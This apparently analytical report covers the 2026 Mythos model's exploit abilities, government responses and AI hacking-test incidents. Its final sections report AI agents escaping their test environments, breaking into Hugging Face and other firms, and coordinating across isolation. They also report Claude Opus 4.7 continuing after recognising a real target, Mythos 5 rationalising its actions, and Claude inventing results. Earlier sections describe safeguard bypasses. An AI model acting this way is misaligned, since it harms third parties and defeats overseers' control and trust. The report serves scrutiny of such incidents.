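Anthropic had been more worried about Mythos developing exploits than about it finding flaws. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos's ability to assemble complete attacks was one of the main reasons for restricting it. Tests of that ability therefore matter most for judging the decision.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with V8's normal defenses on. For each flaw, a model received a description and the code that fixed it, and made three attempts of up to 300 turns. An automatic checker recorded how many of 16 steps the model completed, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

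Mythos completed the final step for 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 completed it for none under the same conditions, and for one when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. The other seven models never completed it. The public models often failed with many turns left, so a higher turn limit would probably not have closed the gap.

Mythos was expensive here too, at about $204 per attempt, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and about $10 for GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's tool. With that tool, GPT-5.5's one complete exploit cost around $1,200, compared with about $1,400 for each flaw that Mythos fully exploited. One success is too few to support a comparison of value, and someone who needed to exploit any of the other 17 flaws could not have bought that ability from OpenAI.

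Lee and Brumley had access to Mythos under a collaboration agreement with Anthropic, and Brumley also works for Bugcrowd, a security company. They published complete records of the public models' attempts but not of Mythos's, so outsiders can check only the public models' results. The automatic checker gives some protection against bias because it tested whether each exploit worked instead of relying on the model's description of its work.

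The gap was much smaller in *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 flaws in several kinds of software. With standard defenses off and a limit of two hours, Mythos exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Both succeeded much less often with defenses on. The results most likely differ because Mythos's advantage lies in getting past strong defenses, so it matters less when they are off. A time limit can also penalize a model for responding slowly, which Lee and Brumley gave as a reason to count turns instead.

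Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large improvement in building exploits, but that its improvement in finding flaws was uncertain.

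### The charge that it was marketing

Bruce Schneier, a security writer who reportedly advises AISLE, called the announcement marketing hype and cited AISLE's experiment. Gary Marcus, who had criticized OpenAI's presentation of o3, also relied on that experiment. Stenberg, who called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt", is a more persuasive critic because he had no product to sell and had seen Mythos's results on his own code.

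Critics often claimed more than the evidence supported. AISLE showed that small models could recognize a flaw when it was pointed out to them, but not that they could do what Mythos did. In May Schneier titled a post *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), but the AISI comparison supported only the narrower claim that GPT-5.5 was about as good as an early version of Mythos at puzzles and at attacking undefended networks. Stenberg's argument was sound for curl, but Firefox's developers could have used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion.

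Other critics accept that Mythos was powerful but question why Anthropic withheld it. Serving large models takes a lot of computing power, and Anthropic reportedly did not have enough to offer Mythos widely. After GPT-5.5's results, The Decoder raised this shortage as a possible explanation and suggested that Anthropic's extra caution may have been unnecessary.

Anthropic could have been both short of chips and worried about misuse. A company with both reasons would have made the same decision in April, so that decision doesn't show which one mattered. Anthropic's later behavior is a little more informative. In October, it still required security professionals to apply for versions of its models that blocked fewer cybersecurity requests. A chip shortage gives a company reason to raise prices or limit usage, but little reason to check its customers' occupations.

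GPT-5.5's public release is the best evidence that Anthropic could have been less cautious, since no catastrophe followed. But GPT-5.5 could almost never complete an exploit against V8's defenses, while Mythos could for nearly half the flaws. AISI also found a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked. This supports Anthropic's argument that it needed better safeguards before a general release.

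Anthropic's announcement was marketing in the sense that it made the company look more capable and responsible, but its central claim about exploits was also largely true.

### Which claims held up

| Anthropic's claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Mythos found serious flaws that people had missed for decades | Confirmed by patched examples and by the Firefox fixes |
| It found thousands, in every major operating system and browser | Plausible, but outsiders could check very few in April |
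| It was a leap in finding flaws | Narrower than presented, because older models found some of the same flaws with a good procedure |
| It was a leap in building exploits | Confirmed, with the largest advantage against well-defended software |
| Such models surpass all but the most skilled people | Partly supported, though companies still needed experts to check the results |
| A general release would have been too dangerous | Reasonable given the exploit results, but untested |

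Mythos's lead lasted longer in some skills than in others. On AISI's network attacks and puzzles, it appeared to last a little over three weeks, from April 7 to April 30. The newer version of Mythos then moved ahead again, though AISI made too few attempts to measure the margin well. In building exploits, Mythos was still well ahead of GPT-5.5 when Epoch AI published its review on June 11, more than nine weeks after the announcement.

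By Epoch AI's estimates, the two models were about four months of ordinary progress apart, so a rival improving at the usual rate would have caught up around August. The estimates are uncertain enough that the true gap could have been much shorter or longer. Anthropic also had the model for at least a month before announcing it, so its private lead was longer than its public one.

### Was withholding Mythos a costly signal?

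Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that the company had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling commercially. But its partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which would pay high prices once their credits ran out. The $100 million in credits cost Anthropic less than that amount, because the figure was based on its prices rather than its computing costs. Companies also commonly use credits to attract business customers.

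If Anthropic was short of computing power, it gave up even less revenue by withholding Mythos, because the same chips could run older models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chips needed for a general release would have brought in $30 million a month running Mythos and $26 million running older models. Withholding Mythos would then have cost $4 million a month instead of $30 million.

A costly signal also has to cost more for a company that lacks the quality it wants to show. Withholding a model loses the same sales whether it is dangerous or harmless, but the developer of a dangerous model also avoids lawsuits and damage to its reputation. In the same example, a developer with spare chips would give up $30 million a month, less running costs, by withholding a harmless model, so it would pretend the model was dangerous only if the publicity were worth more than that. If chips were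 scarce, publicity worth just over $4 million a month would be enough. Anthropic has not published the figures that would show which case it was in.

The decision to withhold Mythos in April was therefore weak evidence that the model was dangerous, and ExploitBench soon provided much better evidence. Anthropic's decision to keep restricting Mythos after GPT-5.5 came out is more revealing. By then Anthropic had received most of the publicity, and customers who could not get Mythos had a strong alternative from its main rival. Restricting the model now meant losing more sales for less commercial benefit, unless Anthropic lacked the chips to offer it more widely.

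## How governments and rivals responded to the Mythos announcement

On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to an urgent meeting about it. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models. No outsider had yet published a test of the model, so the officials must have relied on Anthropic's word and whatever the government had learned in private.

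The public announcement is very unlikely to have caused a meeting held the same day. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributed the meeting to talks that Anthropic was already having with the government about the model. The meeting was also easy to arrange because many of the executives were in Washington for an industry event. The press learned of it on April 9, and Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed it on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). So private briefings probably alarmed the officials first, and their visible alarm then made Anthropic's public claims more believable.

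### From licensing to a voluntary 30 days

The Trump administration was an unlikely regulator and was on bad terms with Anthropic, which it had labeled a "supply chain risk" in March. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the label followed a dispute in which Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

By early May, however, the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that officials had described early plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On May 6 Hassett went further, describing what would have been a licensing system. He said that future models that might create vulnerabilities should reach the public only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune,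 2026).

The idea soon lost support. Tech Policy Press reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had played down Hassett's comments inside the administration. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the White House's AI chief in March but still advised Trump, argued that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems and leave American developers alone.

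The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on May 21. The draft would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing that day, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) named Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as key figures in the lobbying against the order. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), pointed out that a few last-minute calls had stopped an order that claimed no mandatory authority.

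The officials working on the order also disagreed. Bessent thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was responding to Mythos too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order also had the Treasury lead a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It states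 that nothing in its section on new models authorizes mandatory licensing.

The 30-day period ends with a limited release such as Project Glasswing, not a public one. If Anthropic had given officials the full 30 days with Mythos, they would have received the model on March 8. A full 90 days would have meant January 7. Anthropic is known to have had a version that outsiders could try about a month before the announcement, so a 30-day period probably would not have delayed the release, but a 90-day period might have.

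Accounts differ on how much the lobbying achieved. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* described the canceled version as stricter and credited Sacks with securing both the 30-day period and the voluntary terms. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the two versions nearly identical. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the order with a leaked draft and found only one notable change, the cut from 90 days to 30. The draft's terms were already voluntary. A leaked text is better evidence than an anonymous account of who won an argument, so the opponents probably gained little beyond the shorter period.

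### What was already under way

Some policies that people credited to Mythos predated it. One of two sources told Axios, in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, that a plan for the Pentagon to test AI used by federal, state and local governments had been in the works before the model came out. The source's remark concerned only the government's own use of AI, not early access to commercial models.

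| Policy or program | Before the Mythos announcement | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department tests of unreleased models | Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for well over a year | New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5 |
| Pentagon tests of AI that governments use | In preparation, according to one source | Still under discussion in May, and absent from the June 2 order |
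| Early access under a presidential order | No known draft | Up to 90 days in the May draft, up to 30 in the signed order |
| OpenAI's access program for security professionals | Already announced | Thousands of members and more permissive models |

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. This suggests that work on the order began around April 21, two weeks after the announcement. If this is right, Mythos prompted the order, and Anthropic helped to shape a policy that its own claims had created the demand for.

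Without Mythos, the government would probably still have created some test of hacking ability, but later in 2026, with less urgency and a smaller role for the Treasury. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Mythos, and it did nearly as well in some tests of hacking, so officials would soon have faced much the same problem. But GPT-5.5 went on general sale without any emergency meeting of bankers. This may partly be because it was much weaker at building exploits against well-defended software, and because officials were already alarmed by then. Still, the contrast suggests that officials were responding to Anthropic's warning as well as to what the technology could do.

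### OpenAI competes on access

OpenAI announced its Trusted Access for Cyber program before Project Glasswing. The program relaxes a model's safeguards for security professionals whose identity and work OpenAI has checked. In April the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, and on May 7 it introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber to a small group of organizations that protect critical infrastructure. It then combined these models with its coding software in an initiative called Daybreak. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presented the initiative as a direct challenge to Mythos.

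OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explained that the company had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer security requests and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The model's name and timing nevertheless suggested that it was more powerful, and CSIS credited it with capabilities similar to those of Mythos, which was more than OpenAI had claimed.

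The companies competed over who could use their models. Anthropic had given access to about 50 organizations, while OpenAI's program grew to thousands of people and organizations. OpenAI defended its broader access on principle, writing that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". This argument gave customers a reason to complain about the limits that Anthropic had presented as restraint.

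This rivalry pressured Anthropic to widen access, but OpenAI kept its own controls, with the strictest identity checks on its most permissive model. OpenAI's program came before Glasswing, so the dates don't prove that OpenAI was reacting to it, though Anthropic's announcement gave OpenAI a good reason to expand quickly and publicize the expansion.

The contrast with OpenAI hurt Anthropic most in Europe. On May 11, OpenAI offered the European Union access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, contrasted this offer with the Commission's four or five meetings with Anthropic, which had not covered access. Regnier also said that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. LaCasse reported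 in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic had just turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

Three weeks after OpenAI's offer, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Glasswing. That offer may have hastened this, but The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had also demanded access. ENISA then waited about three months while the parties argued over terms and the United States restricted exports of the model. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that by the time ENISA could test Mythos 5, there was a version 5.1 that it could not use.

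### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Glasswing. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government several times about Fable's release and that officials had not objected.

On June 11 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy was on a call about something else, and the officials encouraged him to speak to Bessent. He did so that day, and also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models. Amazon had already informed Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported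 that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of June 12 differ. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., cited an unspecified threat to national security and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. The controls required Anthropic to get a license before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use either model.

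US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the rule also covered the company's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

Amazon's warning set off these events, but the government had other grievances. Its stated concern, iTnews reported, was that Anthropic's models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the developer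 had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

Amazon's motives are unclear. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire, but it also competes with Anthropic and sells other developers' models. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) gave the charitable explanation that Amazon was genuinely unnerved, and quoted analysts who thought Amazon could gain if the leading developer had a setback.

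Amazon's investment makes the charitable explanation somewhat more likely. Anthropic's latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, so a 10% fall would cost Amazon almost $1 billion for every 1% of the company it owned. A rival with no stake would lose nothing by making the same accusation. But this reasoning works only if Jassy expected serious consequences, which Herrera and Nolan could not establish. If he expected officials only to question Anthropic, Amazon risked almost nothing by giving the warning. Fortune (2026) also noted a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If it had, Amazon's decision to speak reveals even less about its motives.

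The larger problem was that companies made these claims about a competitor in private. Officials could examine Amazon's report, but independent security researchers could not challenge it before the government acted. Outsiders know even less about what the other five companies told officials.

### Anthropic's reply and the end of the restrictions

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had obtained only minor results, which other public models could match. The company argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

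Anthropic was in an awkward position because it had spent two months telling people that models of this class were exceptionally dangerous. That warning was compatible with its position on Fable 5, which had safeguards that Mythos lacked. But officials had come to use Anthropic's description of its own model as the standard for singling the company out. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

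Many security executives took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized an open letter that had more than 40 signatures by the evening of June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatures two days later. The signers argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers and that rival models, including Chinese ones, had the same capabilities that had worried officials.

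The letter is fairly good evidence, even though people who use these models for their work had an interest in getting them back, because at least one signer had read Amazon's report. Anthropic shared it with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, and she thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. The signers weren't uncritical admirers of Anthropic, since their letter mentions that security professionals had made fun of Fable's strict safeguards.

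OpenAI publicly stayed out of the argument, though it gained from the gap in the market. On June 22, with Fable 5 still offline, it released a stronger cybersecurity model and let security companies build GPT-5.5 into their own services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). But the government was also cautious about OpenAI's models. That same week, after a government request, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

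Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, he let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after imposing the controls, he lifted them from both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations.

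In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also tightened Fable's safeguards, which then blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The company later tested several less capable models and found that they could match what Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. If those tests are right, the tighter safeguards did very little to make the public safer. The government's promised early access to the models and their safeguards is probably more useful, because it could help officials find a serious problem before a release.

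### How far the announcement changed policy

CSIS argues that Mythos barely changed the administration's approach. The June 2 order made participation voluntary, and most leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. This describes the order fairly, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their latest agreements a month after the Mythos announcement, so part of the "existing industry practice" that CSIS mentions may have been a response to Mythos.

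The events of June 12 are much harder to fit into this account. Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any power to license models, his administration used export law to require a license for two of them. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told them that the administration's letter was "on very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic complied within hours. A person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime", and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 supports that description.

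The announcement arguably informed policy. Its central claim, about building exploits, was largely true, and officials learned of the danger before anyone could buy a model with the same ability. The June 2 order directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. No such organizations were among Glasswing's launch partners. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reported that community bankers had worried about their defenses while large banks got an early look at Mythos.

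The announcement also narrowed the government's attention. The classified test in the order covers hacking and leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, which developers also treat as severe risks. In Europe, officials spent months seeking access to one company's model. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told the European Parliament in May that the discussion was about all the models that would change how Europe prepares for cyberattacks. She also urged lawmakers not to neglect basic security measures. By June, a Reuters report by Foo described early fears about Mythos as apparently overstated.

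Public opinion is a poor guide to the effect of Mythos. CSIS cites polls in which Americans overwhelmingly want federal regulation of AI, but it links this view to concerns about jobs and data centers and doubts about AI's benefits. Anthropic had no public share price in April or June because it was not yet listed. Any study of other companies' shares should start with the leak of March 26, because investors knew about the model before April 7. The June 2 order committed no new money to security and only told the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could pay for AI tools to detect vulnerabilities.

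On balance, Mythos changed the timing and focus of American policy more than the written rules. The worst distortion came in June, when officials treated "Mythos level" as a threshold although the government had not finished the test meant to define one. A published standard would have let Anthropic or officials show whether Fable 5 fell below it. Until one exists, a developer that says its new model is as dangerous as Mythos invites the same restrictions, so it has a reason to understate the danger.

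## The Hugging Face break-in and its disclosure

The Mythos announcement was a warning about possible attacks. Developers also report attacks that have already happened, and these claims can be even harder to check. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't rerun an incident, and the developer usually holds most of the records.

### Anthropic's espionage report

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and described the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

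People still chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic did not explain how it measured the 80–90%. In one of two examples in its full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was only about 3–5%, so the estimate must reflect some other measure or other parts of the campaign.

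Anthropic also withheld the victims' names and its reasons for blaming the Chinese state. It published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could have compared with their own records. Without this information, outsiders could not verify the main claims. Anthropic had good reason to protect the victims, and it may not have wanted to show the attackers how it had caught them.

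Anthropic volunteered that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The admission makes the report somewhat more believable, because a company that only wanted Claude to sound powerful would have left it out. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had given the attack speed as "thousands of requests per second" when the true rate was often several per second.

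Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the report by calling for urgent regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was falling for an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage. LeCun accused the people behind it of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He had a stake in the question, since Meta was then known for releasing such models.

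The report gives little support to LeCun's charge. In it, Anthropic recommended better safeguards and more sharing of information about threats, but not any law. The attackers had also used Anthropic's own closed model, which makes the case a weak argument for restricting open ones, though keeping the model closed let Anthropic ban the attackers' accounts. A month earlier, Amodei had answered a similar accusation from David Sacks by saying that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, largely exempted smaller companies. That is a reasonable answer about startups, but it would not have reassured Meta, which is far too large to benefit.

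A commercial aim is easier to see. Anthropic told readers that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and it advised security teams to experiment with AI. The advice may be good, but the account of how criminals had misused Claude also gave readers a reason to buy it.

### July 2026, day by day

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

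| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity by agents in a hacking test. They let the test continue |
| July 5 | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shuts that system down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes hacking tests |
| July 8–13 | Models reach the internet and later break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
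| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its models to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its own test records and finds three incidents |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline, and Anthropic contacts the organizations its models had affected |
| July 28–29 | OpenAI adds details and names outside investigators |
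| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its findings |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company didn't know which model the attacker had used, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the model's developer had itself reduced the safeguards to measure what its models could do.

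OpenAI (2026) acknowledged this five days later. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and referred to "an even more capable pre-release model". Readers could easily take that phrase as a hint about OpenAI's next product. On July 28, OpenAI said the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also said the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. The next day, it announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, would examine the models' behavior.

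Many people wanted to know more about the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the victim's 23-page account with OpenAI's short update. OpenAI had still not disclosed when it realized its models were responsible, and it was unclear how many had taken part. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune that the company had named two but had called it "a combination of different models". OpenAI's later technical report identified only two.

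In August, a coalition of state attorneys general also demanded transparency from OpenAI. According to the Iowa Attorney General's Office, the coalition believed that OpenAI's failure to ensure its products' safety posed an imminent risk to their states. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) described a state investigation that began a week after OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models. Officials had to ask for information partly because SB 53's 15-day reporting rule may not have covered the break-in.

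### Anthropic's search of its own records

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, each a single attempt by a model at a task. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in six of these runs. The six runs affected three organizations, and the earliest incidents dated to April.

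Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and found all three incidents by the second day. It contacted the organizations on Monday, July 27, and published its findings that Thursday, while still trying to reach one of them. The other two had not noticed the incidents.

This was much faster than in 2025, when Anthropic took about two months to publish what it had learned about the espionage campaign. The cases differ, since in 2025 Anthropic had to identify and shut out a hostile group. The July incidents would also have looked worse the longer Anthropic held back the news.

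### How the three companies described what happened

| | Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI, July 21 | Anthropic, July 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An unknown attacker's AI agent, and weaknesses in its own systems | Models "hyperfocused" on solving a test | A misunderstanding with a testing partner |
| Severity | Limited internal data, with no sign of tampering with public models | "Unprecedented" | Real harm, but only "basic techniques" |
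| Responsibility | Apologized for the disruption | Admitted that its models did it | Would proceed "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
| Products | Advised having a model ready that you can run yourself | Invited defenders to apply for its trusted-access program | Promoted no security product |

OpenAI's explanation focused on its models' determination, and Anthropic's on a mistake in setting up the tests. Both are probably right in what they cover, but OpenAI's left out decisions by its own staff. Its July posts did not mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5. OpenAI disclosed them in a later technical report, where it conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". In its July 21 post, OpenAI described its hacking tests as running in a "highly isolated environment". Sixteen days earlier, it had found that agents in such a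 test had taken control of a system inside the environment.

The two developers played down their responsibility for the damage in opposite ways. OpenAI emphasized how capable its models were. It called the incident unprecedented, attributed it to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and included a chart from the UK AI Security Institute that compared models' performance in long simulated attacks. Its disclosure was therefore also a claim about its models' capabilities. Calling the incident unprecedented might also have led people to blame OpenAI less for failing to prevent it.

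Anthropic emphasized that its models had needed little skill. The models had found no complex vulnerabilities, and in the most serious case they had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. This account was less frightening, but it also implied that a careful check of the test environment could have prevented the harm, as Anthropic acknowledged.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic apologized in its July post, though Hugging Face, the victim, apologized to its users. Anthropic came closer than OpenAI to accepting blame, but its words "as if" leave room for its testing partner, Irregular, which it named several times, to share that blame. In its headline, OpenAI announced that it was partnering with Hugging Face "to address security incident during model evaluation", without saying whose models had attacked whom.

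The least defensible claim in OpenAI's July 21 post was that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI's staff responded to an internal alert on July 19, but according to the technical report, that alert came from later activity on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected that activity to the attack only on July 20, after comparing evidence with Hugging Face. By then, KQED reported, Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion on its own. Readers of the post could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had detected the attack while its models were carrying it out.

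OpenAI was also the most open about promoting its products. It brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access program and encouraged other defenders to apply. Hugging Face's advice served its own business less obviously. Commercial models had refused to help it analyze the attack because they couldn't tell a victim from a criminal, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. It then recommended that other companies have such a model ready, and its business is built around sharing open models. The advice was still sound, and Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards. It later identified the models that had refused as Anthropic's.

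### Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI

Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its account, then listed four ways in which its own incidents were different. All four favored Anthropic.

It found its incidents through a "proactive" review before the victims noticed anything, but it began the review because OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. The earliest incidents had gone unnoticed for about three months, while OpenAI took less than two weeks to discover what its models had done to Hugging Face.

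Anthropic's models had also reached the internet through an open path, while OpenAI's models had used an unknown flaw in the company's software. This suggests that Anthropic's models had done less to defeat their restrictions, and that OpenAI's barriers, though they failed, were stronger than Anthropic's.

The most important difference was that Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to give a model the goals its developers intend. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models had some reason to think the systems they found were part of the exercise. But Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued each time. Mythos 5 concluded that its actions would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was not. Anthropic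 admitted that Mythos 5 had not behaved as it should.

Finally, Anthropic pointed out that its most recent model had stopped when it realized its target was real. This happened in a single run, after the model had already broken into a company's application. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from the three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison. It still featured the result prominently at the end of the post, where it supports the appealing idea that newer models behave better.

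The facts Anthropic disclosed were unusually detailed and often unflattering, and there is no sign that competition distorted them. Competition more likely affected which comparisons Anthropic made. For example, a list that also included how long each company had failed to notice would have been just as accurate and much less favorable to Anthropic.

### What METR found

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

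The largest addition was that the agents had worked together. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's July posts had described what "the models" did without mentioning cooperation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so the concern about a single determined model had been misplaced.

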